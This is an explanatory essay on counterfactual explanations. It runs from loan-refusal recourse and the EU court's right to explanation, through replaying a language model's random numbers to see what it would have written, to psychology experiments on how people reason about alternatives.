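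Another common way to explain a prediction is to give each input a weight that represents its contribution. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that such weights do not explain decisions. Suppose the average applicant earns 60,000, has 10,000 in savings and scores 80,000. Kate's score is 18,000 lower, 10,000 because of her income and 8,000 because of her savings. At the bank's threshold of 67,000, either an average income or average savings would have got her the loan. At a threshold of 75,000, she would have needed both. The weights are the same in both cases, so Kate could not use them to work out what would have got her the loan.

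*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formally defines five types of counterfactual explanation. "If your income had not been 50,000, we would have approved the loan" is false for Kate, because an income of 40,000 would not have helped. "If your income had been 55,000" is true for her, but the bank would refuse someone with that income and no savings. "If your income had been 67,000" would be true for any applicant the bank refused. Nearly all existing methods produce statements like the one about 55,000, which hold only if the person's other details stay the same. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can have every property people might want. For example, a method that mentions only new values, and guarantees a different decision for everyone who has them, will sometimes find no explanation.

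### Searching for the "if" and estimating the "then"

Ann asked what would have happened if she had not taken the aspirin. Kate asks what would have had to be different for her to get the result she wanted. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, use this difference to compare two fields that both talk about counterfactuals. They define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. Researchers who study causes choose the "if" in advance and estimate the "then", while researchers in explainable AI fix the "then" and search for the "if".

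The two tasks are difficult for different reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Ann without aspirin, but the bank can run its program again on an altered copy of Kate's application and see the result. As Shmueli and colleagues point out, this assumes that the bank's program is fixed and always gives the same result for the same input. The bank's difficulty is searching through the possible versions of an application, because one with only 20 yes-or-no details has more than a million. The explanations for Alice's series of treatments needed both causal assumptions and a search.

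The "then" also refers to different things, a headache for Ann and the output of a program for Kate. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who learns that a program would have put him forward if his CV had mentioned Python and AI. This may be true even if he cannot write Python, because the program uses only the CV. It has learned which words tend to go with successful applications, and adding those words would not give him the skills.

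### Is Kate's question counterfactual?

According to the slides from MPI-SWS, a counterfactual explanation "does not answer a counterfactual question but an interventional question". The argument uses a structural causal model in which background factors D determine Kate's details X, and the program calculates its decision from X alone:

D → X → decision = h(X).

To evaluate an explanation, we set all her details to the new values x′. This cuts them off from D, so the decision is h(x′) whatever D may be. We can confirm this with the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Kate's details are evidence about D, but once we have set X, D no longer affects the decision. Her refusal adds nothing either, because anyone with the formula and her details could have worked it out beforehand. The prediction and the counterfactual are therefore the same:

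P(approved | do(income = 55,000, savings = 6,000)) = 1,

P(approved, had income been 55,000 and savings 6,000 | her actual details, refused) = 1.

Kate is asking, after the event, what would have happened in her own case, so her question is a counterfactual query by the usual definition. The tutorial is right that a prediction, made with an interventional calculation, is enough to answer it here. The same would be true for a doctor who had tested for the rare eye condition before treating the patient.

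The predictive and counterfactual answers can differ if the decision involves chance. Suppose the bank approves borderline applications at random, with a probability of 50% for a score of 62,000 and 70% for 64,000. It draws a number between 0 and 100 for each applicant and approves the loan if the number is below that percentage. The forecast for someone with a score of 64,000 is 70%. But Kate was refused at 62,000, so her number was above 50. A score of 64,000 would have got her the loan only if her number was between 50 and 70, which has a probability of 40%. The answers can also differ if the decision depends on information missing from her file, such as a loan officer's impression of her.

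Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations describe only how a decision depends on its inputs. They compare this to a person's beliefs. If a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, then "she would not trust him if he were not a Capricorn" is true, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Making such a statement doesn't require knowing how the world works, so Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, think "contrastive" would be a better name than "counterfactual".

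The distinction matters because Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future. An explanation that serves one of these aims may be useless for another.

### Why the bank refused

An explanation meets the first aim if it correctly identifies a cause of the refusal. In the account of causation that Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed, an input is a direct cause of an output if some change to it would change the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Raising Kate's income to 55,000 would change the decision, so her income was a cause. If the output would change only when several inputs change together, those inputs are joint causes.

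However, it may leave out other causes. An explanation that mentions only Kate's income would not tell her that her savings were a cause in the same sense. A bank could also exploit the choice of distance. If it counted any change of race as enormous, race would never appear in its explanations, even when changing only an applicant's race would have got him the loan. Many methods exclude changes that people cannot make, such as becoming five years younger. This is well meant, but it can also hide the effects of age and race from applicants who may have good reason to ask about them.

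A fuller answer would list every input that could have changed the decision, alone or together with others. The list might be very long, but an applicant could search it for the inputs she suspects.

### What Kate could have done

The explanation keeps Kate's savings at 6,000 while her income rises by 5,000. But if she had earned more, she would probably have saved more. Suppose that people in her position save a fifth of any extra income. An increase of x in her income then raises her score by x + 2 × 0.2x = 1.4x. Her score was 5,000 short, so extra income of 5,000/1.4, or about 3,571, would have been enough. With the full 5,000, she would have had 1,000 more in savings and a score of 69,000.

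This is a counterfactual query that a prediction about typical applicants cannot answer. Suppose savings follow the equation

savings = 0.2 × income + U,

where U is a background factor that averages zero. Someone with Kate's income typically has 10,000 in savings. She has 6,000, so her U is −4,000. If we ignored this and used typical savings, we would calculate that an income of 47,857 is enough for a loan. Kate already earns more than that, and the bank refused her. We get the right answer only if we use her own U.

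Karimi and colleagues use abduction, action and prediction to find recourse, meaning steps that a person can take to get a better decision. Instead of looking for the nearest set of details, they look for the least costly action whose consequences would change the decision. In many models, the new value of a detail that the person does not act on is

old value + f(its causes after the action) − f(its causes before the action),

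where f is the part of the equation that does not involve background factors. For Kate's savings, this is 6,000 + 0.2 × 53,571 − 0.2 × 50,000, or about 6,714.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes listed in an ordinary counterfactual explanation is sure to produce the details it describes only if the changed items do not affect any others. In Kate's case, making those changes would have worked but required more of her than necessary. It would have failed if, for example, a job that paid 5,000 more had required her to spend 3,000 of her savings on a car. Her score would then have been 55,000 + 2 × 3,000 = 61,000, lower than before. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a program predicts a better harvest at that altitude. If the temperature is lower there, the predicted harvest may not improve.

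The researchers also tested their method on German credit records. The program rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of 1,938 over 24 months. The smallest change that would have reversed the rating was for him to be six years older. Their method instead suggested that he wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. It calculated that this would take 42% less effort. For 50 rejected applicants, actions copied from ordinary explanations took on average 39% more effort than the method's suggestions with one type of credit model and 65% more with another. These figures come from linear equations that the researchers fitted to the records, and no applicant tried the advice.

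The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the analyst knows the equations. The analyst could not work out which equation to use from Kate's figures alone. Perhaps people save different proportions of their income, and Kate saves 12% (6,000 of 50,000). Each extra unit of income would then raise her score by 1.24, and she would have needed to earn about 4,032 more. If she had earned only the extra 3,571 that the other equation gives, the bank would still have refused her.

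### Applying again next year

If Kate plans to apply again, her question is about the future. Karimi and colleagues say their calculation covers both what would have been and what will be, as long as the laws that govern the world stay the same. Kate's background factors also have to stay the same. Suppose her savings were 4,000 below the typical amount, and 1,000 of that shortfall came from an unusual car repair. She would still have needed 3,571 more income for her past application to succeed. But next year, without another repair, she can expect 1,000 more in savings on the same income, so about 2,143 more income will be enough. Hoyer's point about tomorrow's dose applies here too.

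Kate also has to be able to follow the advice. Karimi and colleagues distinguish details that cannot change, such as race, from those that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and those they can act on, such as a bank balance. They point out that actions also take different forms. If Kate borrows 2,500 from her family, for example, she adds to her savings and still saves part of her income as before.

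That loan from her family would satisfy the bank's formula without making her more able to repay. The bank uses income and savings because they have correlated with repayment in the past, and that correlation may weaken when people start to change them deliberately. In an example from the slides, by contrast, applicants who follow the bank's explanations become more likely to repay, and more of them get credit. In both cases, widespread use of the explanations changes the population of applicants. The bank may then want to change its formula, so Kate could follow the advice exactly and find that it no longer applies.

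### Contesting the refusal

Kate might instead think that the bank was wrong and want it to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding a reversal. The information should show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it does not have to prove her case. People who ask how to do better next time usually accept that the decision was sound, but Kate disputes it, and the bank may prefer that she finds no error.

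Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit about personality tests in hiring. He had applied for low-skill service jobs. His case depended on the claim that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. He also had to show that he did badly because of his illness and that the illness was not relevant to the work. The same counterfactual might not help another applicant whose illness had affected his performance in earlier jobs.

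Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the one that helps someone contest it is rarely the one that helps him improve. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The extra year may be the nearest change, and Kenji can act on it, but the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to complain. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on that counterfactual whether or not it is the nearest. But an employer who can choose which explanation to give could give only the one about experience.

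Checking every possibility takes a lot of work. A program might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative.

A person may also have grounds for complaint other than discrimination. In another of their examples, a hospital's program predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can use the explanation to contest the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

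Sometimes the information about the person is wrong. Suppose that Kate had 9,000 in savings but the bank mistakenly recorded 6,000. She will notice the error if the bank tells her that savings of 8,500 would have been enough, but not if it tells her that she needed 5,000 more income. Huang and Grote point out that applicants can't be sure of receiving the explanation that exposes a mistake, and that it would be much simpler to show them their records and ask them to confirm the details.

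Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to ask the program a limited number of questions of their choice, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. Kate could then ask about her savings, and Kenji about his race. The number must be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the program or infer private information about other people. They acknowledge that case workers cost money and that well-placed people may learn to manipulate the system. They offer this as one possible arrangement and do not report a trial of it. It follows from their argument that a company cannot identify the most useful question without knowing what the person suspects.

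People free to ask any question would still miss some kinds of discrimination if the program changed only one input at a time. The bank's formula does not use sex, so changing Kate's sex on the form would make no difference. But suppose her employer pays women 5,000 less than men for the same work. If she had been a man, she would have earned 55,000 and the bank would have approved the loan. This calculation traces the effect of her sex on her income, so it needs a model of what determines her income, along with her own background factors.

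The slides from MPI-SWS describe a standard based on this kind of question, called counterfactual fairness. A prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. By this standard the bank's refusal is unfair, although the bank might reply that the employer is to blame. The slides note that the standard can be too strict, because it treats every effect of group membership as a problem. In 1973, for example, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Much of the difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, and people disagree about whether this counts as discrimination by the university.

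### What the EU Court of Justice said

Wachter and colleagues argued in their paper that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. The judges held that the law gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision.

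The judges said that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, they added that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the judgment allows such an explanation without requiring it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says only that such information "could" be appropriate. The judgment does not mention a nearest change, or require that the customer be able to make the change.

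The judges also required that the explanation let the customer understand which of her personal data the company used. Kate's bank would probably fall short if it told her only that she needed 5,000 more in income, because she would not learn that her savings counted. The explanation must also describe the procedure the company actually applied. Dun & Bradstreet gave the Austrian customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. A counterfactual explanation calculated from a formula the company had not used would not help her, however clear it was.

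A customer who suspects an error in her data can rely on the general right to access it, which the judges treated as separate from the right to an explanation. This is close to the remedy Huang and Grote prefer for mistaken records. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

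## What a language model would have written under a different prompt

The bank could answer Kate's question by running its program on altered details, because the same details always gave the same decision. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, usually gives a different reply each time. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A neural network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code called the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The network then calculates new probabilities for the next token.

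A reply therefore depends partly on luck, as Ann's recovery did, but here the luck consists of random numbers that a computer generated and could have kept. If someone runs the model again with an edited prompt, the sampler draws new numbers, and the result answers the decision question of what the model will write. Reusing the old numbers with the edited prompt instead answers the counterfactual query of what the model would have written that time.

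### One word under two prompts

Suppose the sampler is a Gumbel-max model, which picks the word with the highest score. Three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under prompt A, and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 under prompt B.

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Score with prompt A | −0.69 + 0.1 = −0.59 | −1.20 + 1.2 = 0.00 | −1.61 − 0.3 = −1.91 |
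| Score with prompt B | −0.36 + 0.1 = −0.26 | −2.30 + 1.2 = −1.10 | −1.61 − 0.3 = −1.91 |

With prompt A, the model wrote the second word. With prompt B and the same random numbers, it would certainly have written the first. If we run the model again with prompt B and new random numbers, it will write the first word 70% of the time, the second 10% and the third 20%.

Asking a chatbot what it would have written does not answer the counterfactual query. As Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, a model has no record of the sampler's earlier state, so the user gets newly sampled text. Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, is not enough either, because if the program resumes halfway through a reply, the generator repeats the numbers used to sample the opening words.

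### Replaying recorded random numbers

Chatzi and colleagues solve this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. This takes only a few integers per generated token, whereas saving the random numbers themselves would take one number for every token in the vocabulary each time. To replay a reply with an edit, the program keeps the text before the edit, makes the change, and regenerates the rest with the original random numbers.

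In their opening example, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. After "blue" is changed to "purple", resampling the rest of the reply makes the model thank the user for asking, while reusing the original random numbers makes it say that purple is the colour of lavender.

In a longer example, a Captain Lyra finds a magical island and loses everything. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest with the same random numbers. The story began the same way, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of her ship, only the last few words changed. Resampling with new random numbers could have changed the ending without any edit, but here they were the same, so the new name must have caused the happy ending.

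A larger test used replies from two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, to 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers changed one token in the first half of each reply and, separately, one in the second half. They then regenerated everything after the change, once by resampling and once by replaying. For both models, the replayed text was closer to the original, measured by the number of character or token edits needed to turn one text into the other. This is expected because the Gumbel-max sampler has counterfactual stability. The test does not show that the replayed text is the correct counterfactual. That follows from the definition if the same sampler produced the original.

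The researchers also used replay to look for bias. They asked Llama for census records of fictional people and got 114 usable ones, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. This is evidence about the model's associations, not real wages. Researchers could estimate the average effect without replay by resampling many records with the sex changed, but they need replay to say what would have happened to one fictional person's income.

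### Inferring the random numbers from a finished text

Usually nobody has kept the random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer them from the text, which is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. For each word in the text, their program

1. calculates the probabilities that the model gave to every word at that position,
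2. draws a score for the word that appears there, from the distribution of the winning score,
3. draws lower scores for all the other words, and
4. subtracts each word's log-probability from its score, which leaves a set of random numbers that would have produced the text.

Many sets of random numbers would have produced the same text, so the text alone gives us only a probability for each possible counterfactual. If we know only that the model wrote the second word under prompt A, then under prompt B it would have written the first word with a probability of 56%, the second with 33% and the third with 11%. When we knew the actual random numbers, the first word was certain.

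The researchers used the method to compare a model before and after it was edited. One editing technique, MEMIT, rewrites a single fact by changing some of the model's internal numbers. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also tested two ways of steering a model's internal state, one towards honesty and one that changed the gender of people in biographies, as well as the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

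The researchers gave the original models the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let them write up to 25 more tokens. Then they inferred the random numbers used in sampling and reused them in the edited models. Few of the sentences had anything to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise technique, but even the sentences from its edited models differed from the originals by 10–15%.

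They also collected 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% of the replayed versions put the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

Resampling could have estimated how often the edited model outputs "Rome", but not which details of a particular sentence changed because of the edit, since two runs of an unedited model also differ.

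### Samplers with the same probabilities

Inverse transform sampling, a common alternative to adding a random number to every word's score, draws one number between 0 and 1. It lists the words in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of that range as long as its probability, and picks the word whose stretch contains the number. With the words in their original order, the second word occupies the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 under prompt A. Under prompt B, the first word occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.7 and the second the stretch from 0.7 to 0.8. If the model wrote the second word under A, it would therefore have written the first under B with a probability of two thirds.

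If the program lists the third word before the second, the second word occupies 0.7 to 1 under prompt A. Under B, the third word occupies 0.7 to 0.9, so a model that wrote the second word under A would never have written the first word under B.

| Method | First word under B | Second word under B | Third word under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max sampler | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| One random number, words in the order 1, 2, 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
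| One random number, words in the order 1, 3, 2 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Running the model again | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The first three rows assume that the model wrote the second word under prompt A. Under either prompt, a given word is equally likely with all three samplers, so we could not tell them apart from any amount of output. The three models of the aspirin trial likewise made the same predictions but gave different counterfactuals.

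Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max sampler partly because its answers do not depend on an arbitrary order of the words. *TACC* (2026), which deals with causal models for categories, also describes the sampler as symmetric in the categories. Ravfogel and colleagues add a mathematical argument about samplers that add independent random numbers from one distribution to the words' scores and pick the word with the largest sum. With more than two words, such a sampler can reproduce a language model's probabilities only if the distribution is Gumbel. But this does not explain why a sampler should add random numbers at all, and they acknowledge that other samplers also have counterfactual stability.

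Chatzi and colleagues repeated their comparison with inverse transform sampling. Replayed text was still closer to the original than resampled text, but not as close as with the Gumbel-max sampler. So the 10–15% difference after the MEMIT edits probably depends on the sampler too, and the same edits might have produced a larger difference with another sampler.

For a real reply, however, an engineer can look up which sampler the code used. If it used inverse transform sampling, replaying Gumbel numbers shows what a different program would have written, one that produces each text with the same probability as the real one. The code may also limit the choice to the most likely words. If it allowed only two, the model could not have written the second word under prompt B, whatever the random numbers.

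### Student essays and automated agents

The method needs further assumptions when a person wrote the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) want to show students an improved version of their own work rather than somebody else's model essay. They treat the student's text as though a language model had written it, infer the random numbers that would have produced it, and reuse those numbers with a prompt that asks for a higher score. A setting, β, multiplies the random numbers, so a higher β keeps the new text closer to the student's.

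They compared this with three other methods on 4,689 summaries by schoolchildren. Agreement between the intended score and an automated marker's score was 0.668, where 1 is perfect, against 0.327 for the best alternative. Similarity to the student's text was 0.391. One of the other methods reached 0.498, but its texts rarely earned the intended score (agreement of 0.103). Teachers hired by the researchers found the new versions more similar to the students' work.

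These results support the method as a teaching tool, but they are not evidence of what the student would have written, because no sampler produced the student's essay. If β is not 1, the replayed text also does not follow the language model's own probabilities.

When a language model acts on the world, the outcome also depends on chance events in its surroundings that are not known. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a model that turns a user's request into actions, receives feedback from its surroundings and writes a report. The random numbers behind the actions and the report are known because the software generated them. The method estimates the chance events in the surroundings from the recorded actions and feedback, then runs a simulator with the estimates. It can compute exactly the first action the model would have taken under another request, but the accuracy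 of everything that depends on the feedback is limited by the estimates and the simulator.

### Evidence for claims about a model's workings

Researchers sometimes use "counterfactual" for measures that don't replay a recorded run. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the "counterfactual importance" of each sentence in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The method regenerates the text many times from the point where the sentence begins, keeps the runs in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place, and compares their final answers with those of runs that contained the original sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) refines the measure, because a model often brings a deleted idea back later in its reasoning. Both measures address a decision question, which is how the final answers change, on the whole, if the model writes something else at that point. That may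 be what a researcher needs, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the recorded run.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Activations are the numbers the model calculates between the prompt and the output.

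| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in one layer predict refusal | An observer can detect refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism for refusal, or it will work against new tricks |
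| Counterfactual | For one prompt that tricked the model, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

They ask researchers to state what quantity they measured, which level their method reaches and which level their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level than the method reaches, the researchers should run further experiments or choose weaker words, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". They should also list the explanations they have not ruled out, what they varied to check the result, and which models and prompts the result covers.

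Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often claims and evidence differ. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Typically, a paper changed a component, saw an effect, and called the component "the circuit" for a behaviour. They stress that this finding is about wording, not whether the results are reliable.

The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main classification with human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims under identical instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper's instructions to the models also treat the verb "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while its checklist for researchers lists it as an example of an association.

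They also leave open when changing activations answers a counterfactual query. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if one layer had held the activations from a prompt about the Colosseum. They say that standard experiments lack the causal model needed to infer the background factors of that run. But a network's calculation from prompt to probabilities normally involves no chance, so repeating the run with the changed activations should give the counterfactual probabilities, just as rerunning the bank's program gave the answer for Kate. Finding the word itself also requires the sampler's random numbers. Neither step would show that this layer handles the locations of other landmarks, or that no other part of the network could have had the same effect.

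## How people reason about choices already made

A computer can replay a reply exactly if it has stored the random numbers, but a person looking back on a choice has only a memory of what happened and a rough idea of how things work. Psychologists have tested whether people still treat "what would have happened?" as a separate question from "what will happen?". More recently, they have tested whether counterfactual explanations help people understand a program's decisions.

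### Billiard balls and a moving block

Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, showed people clips in which two billiard balls, A and B, collide and B then goes through a gate or misses it. He asked 50 people whether B would go through the gate if A weren't there. Psychologists call this a hypothetical question. It is a kind of decision question, because people must predict an intervention's effect before anyone has seen the result. He asked another 60 people whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there.

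The two answers differed because a block in front of the gate moved in some clips and stayed put in others. If the block starts in the way and then slides clear, someone who has seen only the start should expect it to stop B, but someone who has watched the whole clip knows that the gate would have been open.

People's answers followed this logic. On a 0 to 100 scale, ratings for the hypothetical question were about 19 points higher when the block started clear of the gate. The block's final position made no reliable difference. For the counterfactual question, the final position shifted ratings by 57 points and the starting position by only 6.

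Another 67 people rated how far ball A had caused the result. Across the eight clips, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the counterfactual answers and 0.24 with the hypothetical ones. The 0.99 somewhat overstates the match. Ball A made a difference to the result in four of the clips and none in the other four, so the ratings fell into two clusters, and any judgment that sorted the clips the same way would correlate strongly with them. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the clips, are 0.79 and 0.40. But the hypothetical answers could not separate the two groups of clips, because they did not reflect where the block went.

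These people might have worked out the counterfactual only because the experiment drew attention to it. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that recorded eye movements. When people judged whether ball A caused the result, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision ended near the path that ball B would have taken without A. The proportion was about the same when they answered the counterfactual question itself, but only 8% when they just judged where a ball had gone. So people seem to imagine the alternative when they think about causes, even if nobody asks them to.

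### Two paths to the same star

The billiard clips don't involve any choices. *That was close!*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, repeats the comparison with a player in a simple computer game who takes either a red or a blue path to a star and wins by reaching it within ten moves. Doors on the paths open and close at random. The two paths always look equally good at the start, and the player cannot switch paths.

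In one set of three rounds, the player takes the red path, its door stays shut for all ten moves, and the player loses. The rounds differ only in the door on the blue path, which stays shut, opens just in time, or opens early. Because the rounds start identically, a forecast for the blue path should be the same in all three, even though what would have happened on that path differs.

The researchers divided 100 people into two groups of 50. People who answered before each round mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale, since they could not know what the doors would do. Those who answered afterwards were usually confident, and their answers varied widely between rounds. A third group of 50 rated statements such as "The player lost because they took the red path this time." Over 18 rounds, these ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the counterfactual answers given after each round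 and 0.21 with the hypothetical answers given before.

A rival explanation is that people look only at the final scene and do not imagine anything. Wu and colleagues tested this with a formula based on who won and which doors were open at the end. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, and its typical error was smaller than that of the counterfactual answers (12.3 points against 15.7). But the researchers had fitted seven numbers in the formula to the same ratings it was predicting, whereas the counterfactual answers came from other people and involved no fitting. The formula also gave the same rating to rounds that ended with the same doors open, even if a door had opened too late in one round and early enough in another, but people rated these rounds differently.

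Even so, people's use of "because" did not depend only on the counterfactual. When the other path would have led to the same result, they still gave the player's choice more credit or blame than the counterfactual answers implied, and some did so in every round. Both paths looked the same at the start, so saying that the player lost because of the red path was not a criticism of the decision.

### Who should get the thank-you sticker?

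A child can often answer a question such as "Would the leaves have fallen if there had been no wind?" from general knowledge, without thinking about what happened. The grammar of such questions is also difficult. In *Dropping things*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems with a story in which a character called Granny drops two objects. Two friends catch one each, but Granny has only one thank-you sticker, which should go to the friend who prevented the worse accident.

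They ran three versions, with 480 children and 90 adults in all. When Granny dropped an egg and a basketball, children did better than chance from an estimated age of 3.95 years. But they might have preferred one of the objects, so in the next version she dropped two identical ones, such as two basketballs, one of which was above a carton of eggs. The estimated age rose to 4.71. Children could still have worked out the danger before anything fell, so in the last version they saw what was underneath only after the friends had caught both objects. The estimated age was then 5.02. Children performed nearly as well as adults by about age seven.

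These ages apply to children who could keep track of the story. The researchers excluded 257 others, many of them aged three, who failed a warm-up question about which friend was where. The last version also tests only part of what a counterfactual query can require. A child has to imagine a past event going differently but can't learn anything about hidden background factors from the catch, so general knowledge of balls and eggs is enough once the child sees the scene.

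Questions about other people's reasons seem harder. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an experiment about Betty, who wants to write a letter to a friend until her father tells her to do her homework. Children had to say why she would have been writing if he had not told her to do her homework. About two thirds of six-year-olds answered correctly, and by eight most children did.

### How much people learn from the outcome

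In the ball and path experiments, people answering the counterfactual question could see everything relevant, including the door on the path not taken, but Ann cannot see what would have happened to her headache without aspirin. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied a case closer to hers, where people must infer hidden causes from what happened.

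In their introductory example, someone cooks bacon, sets off the smoke alarm and annoys the neighbours. The question is whether the neighbours would have been annoyed if the alarm had not gone off. Suppose something else annoys them on 20% of days, and an alarm annoys them 67% of the time. The predicted chance that they are annoyed on a day without an alarm is then 20%. But on this day they were annoyed, which raises the probability that something else was annoying them to 0.20/0.736, or about 27%. Pearl's three steps give this 27% as the counterfactual answer.

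In one model of human reasoning, people's answers fall between these two figures. The model's weight is 0 for someone who ignores what happened and gives the prediction, and 1 for someone who follows Pearl's method completely. A weight of 0.5 gives an answer just under 24%.

To estimate the weights, the researchers taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. The students first answered general questions, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. They then read about five particular mice and answered similar questions about them. One mouse, Harold, had all four hormones, and the students judged how likely he would have been to have A if B had been absent.

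The two sets of answers differed, so the students used what they knew about Harold. But the median weight was only about 0.26, which would give 22% in the bacon example. About a fifth of the students barely distinguished the two kinds of question, and a model that ignores the particular mouse fitted their answers best. A few students had weights above 0.75.

A low weight need not be a mistake, because background factors may only partly carry over. The students may also have understood the question differently from Pearl. They had to imagine that B "had been observed to be absent", which encourages the backtracking that Pearl's method rules out. The 0.26 figure may therefore not apply to questions about changing an action.

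The experiment also did not settle how people reach their answers. A rival model, in which people start from the actual case and take a few random mental steps towards what is typical, fitted almost exactly as well as the weighted average. Both models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average counterfactual answers, but 0.64 with individual students' answers.

### What people change when they look back

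Participants in these experiments were told which event to imagine differently. When people choose for themselves what to change, their choices follow a pattern. Byrne gives the example of a man who drives home by an unusual route and is hit by a drunk driver. People tend to say that the drunk driver caused the crash, but that it wouldn't have happened if the man had taken his usual route.

The difference also appears when both questions call for the best explanation. In an experiment that Byrne describes, a woman can win chocolates by doing a sum in her head in 30 seconds. She picks one of two envelopes, finds the harder sum inside, and fails. People who completed the sentence "It wouldn't have happened if..." mostly wrote that she should have picked the other envelope. People who completed "It happened because..." mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit and the lack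 of pen and paper, as often as things within it.

According to Byrne, people look for whatever they can most easily imagine being different, which is often something unusual or under someone's control. If she is right, a doctor who asks "What if I had done something else?" will notice her own choices more readily than the course of the disease, regardless of which mattered more.

People also think of causes more broadly than the "but for" test does. In one clip Gerstenberg discusses, ball A hits ball B, which knocks ball E through the gate. E would have gone through without B, but people still gave B a fairly large share of the responsibility. In another clip, E would have missed without B, but people gave B little responsibility. Gerstenberg attributes this to people caring about how a ball brought about the result, as well as whether it made a difference.

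### Learning from an app's explanations

When a bank tells Kate that a higher income would have got her the loan, it assumes that this helps her understand the decision. For years, few researchers tested this assumption. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review that found only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

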